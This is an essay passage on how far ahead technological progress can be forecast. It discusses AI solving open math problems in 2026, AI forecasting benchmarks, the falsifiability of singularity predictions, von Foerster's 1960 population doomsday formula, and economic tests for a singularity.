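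People could still have predicted that AI was about to solve hard problems in general, without knowing which ones or how. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at a dinner the evening before the announcement asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He answered that one shouldn't be sure of such things anymore. This was a good forecast, although it gave no date. He had seen AI make partial progress and had widened his estimate.

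A wide spread of this kind also helped other forecasters. In June 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, but the 17 forecasters gave a 26.5 percent chance to a date before 2030. The question requires AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result, so even the events of 2026 may not settle it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, is similarly withholding the money for the Riemann proof until mathematicians understand it.

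Counting many problems together gives stronger evidence that something changed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found that 32 of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Even a forecaster who extrapolated from the record year, when four were resolved, would have expected only two in six months.

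The surprise was mostly about timing. People had talked for decades about AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, but most mathematicians did not think it was close. OpenAI's release of October 6 included a partial result on the hypothesis. One of these mathematicians, Tim Santens, says in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction".

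The same release suggests that forecasters might do better by predicting totals instead of individual results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and presented results on 372 of them, or about 9 percent. Given another thousand problems of similar difficulty, someone could reasonably predict that the same model would make progress on about 90 without knowing which ones, just as an insurance company knows roughly how many houses will burn down next year but not whose. The prediction horizon for the total could be years longer than for any one problem.

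Forecasters have had trouble adjusting. In the week after the Riemann proof, betting odds that someone would settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The odds rose because people had changed their minds about AI, since the problem itself was the same as before. Mowshowitz thought that 5 percent had been too low and that the jump was an overreaction.

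### AI systems as forecasters

AI may also lengthen the horizon by making forecasts itself, much as machine learning has done for the weather. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares language models with people on questions about real events. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expects AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expects it to take one or two.

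A reader objected that the test compares one model's forecast with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than a single member's forecast. A model could therefore already be better than most individual superforecasters and still lose. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues instead that AI's forecasting ability has been exaggerated, and that people and AI will do best together. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

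AI forecasters are improving quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that the best models gain about 0.9 points a month on a score that compares forecasters answering the same questions. Good supporting software, which might let a model search for news several times before answering, adds another 5 to 11 points, or as much as about nine months of progress in the models themselves.

These gains show better forecasting at short lead times. A tournament that lasts a few months can't show whether AI systems can forecast further ahead than people can, because testing that requires questions about events years away. Even if AI systems can, the horizon for technology might not lengthen, since the same models are speeding up the research that people want them to predict.

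Claude did no better than most people at predicting its own achievements. Mowshowitz recounts that when asked how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". The crude baseline based on the problem's age gives 0.07 percent for the same period. Claude later recognized that its biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

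## Why the estimates are hard to validate or falsify

Many forecasts about AI are easy to check because they come due within a year or so. A claim that people can foresee technology twenty years ahead takes twenty years to check, and the result shows how far ahead people could see when the claim was made. An estimate of today's prediction horizon is therefore a forecast of how accurate today's other forecasts will be.

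### Waiting for the results

In late 2026, the most recent twenty-year forecasts that anyone can score are from 2006. Ten-year forecasts from 2016 have also come due, but if they were accurate, they show only that the horizon in 2016 was at least ten years. To estimate the horizon for 2026, a researcher has to extrapolate from these older results, which requires her to assume how the horizon changes over time when that is what she is trying to find out.

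A short horizon is easier to test. In October 2000, Adrian Tymes's friends had given up predicting even a year or two ahead. Someone could have asked them for forecasts anyway and scored those forecasts by the end of 2002.

The wait also makes early results misleading. In late 2025, Metaculus users expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved in 2059. The proof came in 2026, so their forecast already counts as a failure. If the forecast had been right, nobody could have known until 2059. Forecasts that fail because the event came early are settled first, so an early tally of long-range forecasts can make the horizon look shorter than it is. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends while most of the patients are still alive. They record that each of these patients survived for at least a certain time, and someone studying forecasts could do the same for forecasts that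 are still unresolved.

Slow results also keep forecasters from improving. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reviewed research on when experts have good judgment and found that quick feedback is one of the most important conditions. Most people who predict when AI will match humans get no feedback at all.

### Readings that don't match

Two readings of the horizon are comparable only if the questions, the forecasters and the tolerance stay the same, and they rarely do.

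MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, is an example of how the questions change. The best models now score close to the maximum, so anyone can forecast next year's top score to within a few points. Researchers have therefore moved to harder tests, where scores change quickly and forecasters make larger errors. The switch shortens the measured horizon even if AI is no harder to predict than before. Keeping the old test would also mislead, because it would make AI look almost perfectly predictable.

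The forecasters and the error tolerance also differ between estimates. Kurzweil is a bolder forecaster than Kahn and Wiener were, and a looser tolerance nearly tripled the horizon for the cost of solar modules. A careless reader could easily mistake such differences for changes in the world.

### Evidence that counts only one way

People on both sides of the debate about the singularity tend to remember the predictions that suit them. In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed the idea of a singularity by listing futurists' predictions from his childhood that had not come true, such as domed cities, jet packs and nuclear-powered cars. Kurzweil's admirers can answer with a list of his successes, but he has made so many predictions that some were bound to come true. We can't work out from either list how often predictions succeed.

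People can also interpret the same record in a way that protects the idea of a wall. Someone who believes in one can point out that forecasters were off by nine years on the Riemann hypothesis only days before the proof. If a critic replies that the median forecast for the FrontierMath test was almost exactly right a year ahead, the believer can say that the wall is more than a year away. Each response is reasonable, but someone who always reasons this way will never find evidence against the wall.

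The rules of probability don't allow this. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, a short horizon, which had a 54 percent chance, raised the forecaster's probability from 10 percent to about 17, and a long one lowered it to about 2. Her average probability after looking is

0.54 × 17% + 0.46 × 2% ≈ 10%

The average has to equal the probability she started with. If she instead ignores a long horizon and stays at 10 percent, her average is almost 14 percent, so she can expect to become more confident just by looking, whatever the truth is.

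Believers in the singularity can also protect the idea by moving the date. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030. If it hasn't arrived by 2031, his estimate will have been wrong, but a believer can still say that the singularity is late, because no amount of waiting can disprove the claim that it will happen someday.

If a predicted date passes without a singularity, people should become more doubtful that one will ever come. Someone in 1993 might have given a 50 percent chance to a singularity by 2030, 20 percent to a later one, and 30 percent to there never being one. If 2030 passes without a singularity, the first possibility is gone and the other two keep their ratio of 20 to 30. She should now think it 60 percent likely that there will never be a singularity, twice her original figure. If she instead moves her 50 percent to a later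 date, her estimate that it will never happen stays at 30 percent, and she has ignored the evidence.

### Historicism

The blogger Christian Perone argues in *The same old historicism, now on AI* that singularity forecasts have a more basic fault because many futurists treat exponential curves as laws of history, the mistake that Popper called historicism.

Perone considers the forecasts relevant to our future but objects that futurists present personal predictions as science. Perone quotes Popper's remark that prophets run little risk of exposure, because they can always say that less sweeping predictions are permissible, and there is no clear line between those and fortune-telling. Popper's remark is a good description of what happens when someone moves the date of the singularity.

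In the best reply, a reader of the post who spent fourteen years at Gartner, a technology research firm, recommends that forecasters write down their starting facts and the reasoning that leads from them to the prediction. When the date arrives, they can find out what they missed. Gartner audited the forecasts of the reader's five-person security team and found that about 82 percent were right.

That figure is weak evidence, as hit rates usually are, because we don't know how hard the predictions were. The reader also agrees that futurology isn't a science. But the reply shows that people can make forecasts about technology and judge themselves by the results, which is most of what Perone could reasonably ask for.

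By Popper's own test, a claim is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. "The singularity will come by 2045" passes this test, but "the singularity will come" does not, because it sets no date by which it could be proved wrong. Perone is therefore right about many statements of the idea, but not all. Popper also distinguished trends from laws, because a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. A forecaster who extends an exponential curve can answer this objection by stating which conditions she assumes will continue.

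### Always twenty years away

If people say out of habit that the singularity is twenty years away, their estimate is no evidence of when it will come. Armstrong and Sotala tested whether they do, using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range.

Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 percent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the next fifty years, only 20 percent would have fallen in that range. Of the 33 non-expert predictions, 13 (39 percent) fell in the same range. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

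Armstrong and Sotala call this weak evidence that experts prefer that range. That seems fair, since most of the experts predicted dates outside it, and their predictions often differed by fifty years. One suggested motive for predicting a date about twenty years away is that it makes a researcher's work sound important without risking embarrassment before the end of their career.

Another theory is that people expect the singularity just in time to save their own lives. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, noticed that several of her colleagues expected to copy their minds into computers. In a 1993 talk, she compared the dates they gave with the years they would turn seventy, and found that they matched. She didn't keep the data. In The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly later named the idea the Maes-Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Kelly collected more predictions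 and found that about half put the singularity within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lives to be a hundred.

Predictions fit the theory more easily once the assumed lifespan rose from seventy years to a hundred. Kelly's version is also weaker than Maes's observation, because it requires only that most hopeful predictions fall within the predictor's lifetime. A forty-year-old who habitually predicts arrival in twenty years will fit it even if thoughts of death had no influence on the estimate.

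Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger version, in which people expect AI at about the time they will die. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, 12 (22 percent) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before that point to thirty years after it, about 17 percent would have been that close. The difference is small, so there is little evidence that fear of death determines the dates.

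More recent forecasts are shorter than the usual twenty years. Half of the participants in AI Digest's survey gave dates no more than about five years away, and METR's Thomas Kwa expected AI research to be almost completely automated in about six years. These people follow AI closely and are not a random sample, but they have apparently responded to what AI can do.

Answering "five years away" may also be turning into the new habit. We can find out by asking the same people again. If they have a real date in mind, the number of years they give should shrink by about one each year, unless they learn something that changes their minds. If they still say five years in 2029, habit is the more likely explanation.

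### The doomsday that could be checked

A forecast of a singularity can be precise enough to fail. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in the journal *Science* saying that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They had fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of past population:

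population = 179 billion ÷ τ^0.99

Here τ is the number of years left until late 2026. Under this formula, the population doubles whenever about half of the remaining time passes. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, by the formula, the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

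| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% too high |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 55% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | More than 3 times too high |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | Nearly 12 times too high |

For over thirty years, the formula predicted world population well. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the table shows that he was right. A forecaster who used the formula in 1960 and tolerated errors of 20 percent would have had a prediction horizon of a little over forty years. The curve's long success was therefore poor evidence that the singularity it predicted was real.

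The formula also makes a prediction for every year before its final date, and by 2010 it was already badly wrong. Yearly predictions are a great advantage because they let a gauge fail early. If the final date were the only test, a defender could cite the fit's margin of error of five and a half years and insist on waiting until the middle of 2032.

The date was partly a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that November 13 was von Foerster's birthday. The historian Alan MacEachern thinks this theatrical touch is why people remember the paper. They mostly remember the joke rather than the paper's three decades of good population forecasts.

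Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected doomsday and thought that some kind of limit would bring population under control. Von Foerster's paper supports this. It recommends a mechanism for holding population steady, which would require cutting the average family to just over two children, and its headline claim depends on population continuing to grow as it had before. That assumption failed, and anyone who used the formula to forecast had to make it.

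Other researchers have since estimated different dates. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* fits a related curve to population and economic data and gets 2052, give or take ten years. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* uses data up to 2023 and gets 2030 by extrapolating the hyperbolic growth that began around 1700. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the curve and notes that a doomsday around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well.

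Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the population data of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. These errors are about 14 to 26 percent of the time that was left, but they are measured against the date from the 1960 fit, not against an observed event. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, conclude that getting a reliable date from such curves is "almost impossible", partly because the date depends so much on the last data point.

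The idea has also survived the failure of the population trend. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, explains the old hyperbola as a cycle in which more people made more discoveries, which in turn fed more people. The cycle broke when population growth slowed, and the singularity was "cancelled". He suggests that AI might restore it by turning money into researchers without needing more people. This may well be right, but it is a new hypothesis that needs its own test, because the centuries of data that fitted the old one can't count as evidence for it.

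### Economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2017) designed several tests to track whether economic growth is about to take off. He asked whether information can easily replace the economy's other inputs, such as labor, energy and raw materials. If it can, falling computing costs could make the economy grow faster and faster. Otherwise, better computers eventually stop mattering, because growth depends on whatever is still scarce.

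One of Nordhaus's tests used American spending on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929. If people easily switch to whatever is getting cheaper, goods with fast-falling prices should take up a growing share of spending, but in general they didn't. Nordhaus concluded from all his tests that the singularity was not near. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that in the version of his paper published in 2021, he put economic growth of 20 percent a year at least a century away.

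In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one reader objected that Nordhaus's paper relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very opinionated model. Economic tests may also give their warning late. If AI suddenly began to improve itself, the effects might appear in national accounts only after the decisive step.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the scoreboard. It keeps three of Nordhaus's six indicators and adds nine. It fits a trend to each indicator's data up to 2019 and simulates the range of values that would be normal afterwards. A value above 95 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a transformation, one between 80 and 95 percent as mild evidence, and one in the bottom 20 percent as evidence against.

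On July 1, 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. By chance, two or three of the twelve would be in the top 20 percent, so six is somewhat high, although many of the indicators tend to move together. The two strong indicators were the share of income that goes to owners of capital and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Both were continuing an old upward trend, which can count as evidence because the simulations hold each trend flat after 2010.

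People could reasonably dispute that choice, but they can see what it is. The lab also explains why it dropped three of Nordhaus's indicators. For example, he expected capital per unit of output to rise before a singularity, while the lab thinks it would eventually fall, so the indicator can't serve as a test until people agree on which direction counts as evidence.

The argument over American productivity shows the value of fixed thresholds. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported in February that the expert thought productivity growth had doubled in 2025. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the rise looks more like 2009, when firms cut labor faster than output, than like the boom of the 1990s. In July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab applied its own thresholds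 and found that labor productivity showed no break from recent levels.

### Curves, milestones and symptoms

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Cam Pedersen, 2026) fits hyperbolic curves to five measures of AI progress. The post is partly a joke and includes a countdown to the millisecond, but its method can yield no date, a result that more serious attempts often don't allow.

For each measure, Pedersen tried many possible singularity dates and checked which gave the best fit. If a measure is growing along a straight line, the fit keeps improving as the date moves further away, so the "best" date is the last one tried. This happened with MMLU scores, the price of running models and the time between major releases. The fourth measure, the share of code written by AI, had only two data points, which this kind of curve can always fit perfectly. Only the number of research papers about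 "emergent" behavior in AI gave a particular date, in 2034.

Pedersen's conclusion that machines are improving at a steady rate doesn't follow, because a score that can't exceed 100 percent can't grow hyperbolically however fast AI improves. The length of tasks that AI can complete has no such ceiling, and its growth has sped up. Pedersen also concludes that people are getting excited about machines faster and faster, which may be right. But if the only curve heading for a singularity measures human attention, it has the same weakness as Hillis's remark about the year 2000.

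*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes measuring the feedback directly. Its main quantity, p, is the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1 percent, the same as φ in the growth equation Sandberg discussed. A claim that a singularity is coming requires a period in which p is above 1 and physical limits, such as the supply of power, don't constrain improvement. If p is never above 1, the claim fails. The test is clear, but it depends on a meaningful scale for capability, and nobody has agreed on one.

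Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, counted major milestones in history. He says that the accelerating trend popular with believers in the singularity implied five new milestones in about two decades, and that none have occurred. A curve that Bellina and colleagues fitted to a similar list implies between four and five from 2000 to 2026. The lack of new milestones would damage the case for the trend if everyone agreed on what a milestone is, but someone who ranks recent AI models with the invention of writing would say that at least one has occurred.

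Vinge's symptoms from 1998 have similar problems. He did name a result that would count against his prediction. If strict, predictable engineering remained the norm for very large programs, he would bet that software would hold back progress and there would be no singularity. The animal-like systems he hoped to see instead were due by 2013 at the latest. Large neural networks, which developers train instead of writing line by line, fit his description fairly well. But they became dominant several years after that date, and he didn't say whether a late symptom counts.

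He was vaguer about lasting technological unemployment, which he distinguished from jobs moving between industries. He didn't specify an unemployment rate or how long it would last. A testable prediction might be that unemployment will stay above 10 percent for five years while the economy keeps growing.

### A horizon gauge that could fail

The prediction horizon could be a proper gauge if a research group fixed the rules before collecting the forecasts. For example:

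- Every year, the group asks the same hundred numerical questions, about things like the price of solar modules, the cost of sequencing DNA, electricity use and the length of tasks that AI can complete. It avoids anything with a ceiling.
- The questions have lead times of one, two, five, ten and twenty years.
- A panel of people answers them, and the group recruits the panel in the same way each year. A computer program also answers them, using one method of extrapolation that never changes.
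- A forecast is good if it is within a factor of two of the truth. The horizon is the longest lead time at which at least 70 percent of the forecasts are good and the typical error is at least 20 percent smaller than with a forecast of "no change".

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that comes from hard work and money, which people can predict quite well, from progress that needs a new insight, such as resolving the Riemann hypothesis. The group should report questions about each kind separately, because their horizons probably differ.

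The unchanging program serves the same purpose as ECMWF's older forecasting system. The group could also run it on old data and get its first readings without waiting decades.

Next, someone who believes in the gauge has to say what would prove her wrong. Suppose she expects hyperbolic growth and a singularity in 2045. From old data, the group finds that the horizon was 14 years in 2010, which is 40 percent of the 35 years then remaining. Applying the same percentage to later years, she predicts a horizon of 10 years in 2020, 6 in 2030 and 2 in 2040. The table shows when forecasts with each lead time should stop being good, and when people would find out.

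| Lead time | Forecasts fail if made after | First failures appear | Warning before 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2020 | 2030 | 15 years |
| 5 years | Mid-2032 | Mid-2037 | 7.5 years |
| 2 years | 2040 | 2042 | 3 years |
| 1 year | Mid-2042 | Mid-2043 | 1.5 years |

Long forecasts give the earliest warning because they start to fail so much earlier than short ones, even though their results take longer to come in. With these numbers, the warning time is always one and a half times the lead time.

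If ten-year forecasts made between 2021 and 2025 are still good when checked between 2031 and 2035, her version of the gauge is wrong. She can't then save it by changing the date, the 40 percent or the standard for a good forecast. She could propose a new version, but it would have to be tested afresh by predicting results that nobody has seen yet.

Even if the ten-year forecasts fail, that won't show that a singularity is coming, because the horizon could also be shrinking exponentially. Exponential change that gave the same horizons of 14 years in 2010 and 10 years in 2020 would give about 7 years in 2030, compared with 6 for hyperbolic growth. If the horizon for a single question typically differs from the average by six years, the average of a hundred independent questions would be uncertain by about 0.6 years, which is too much to tell 6 from 7 with confidence. The questions would not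 be fully independent either, since a war or a pandemic could spoil many of the forecasts at once. By 2040 the two predictions would be 2 years and about 5, which is a large enough difference to measure, but the result would be available only between 2042 and 2045.

Accurate forecasts would not count against a sudden jump or a fixed date beyond which prediction fails, since neither has to reduce how far ahead people can predict before it arrives.

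The group would also learn nothing about developments that none of its questions cover. It could partly fix this by having outside experts list the ten most important new technologies each year and checking whether any of the questions from ten years earlier had touched on them. If the share missed grew from one decade to the next, that would be the closest anyone has come to measuring what Vinge's science fiction writers complained about. But experts in 2036 may judge importance differently from experts in 2026.
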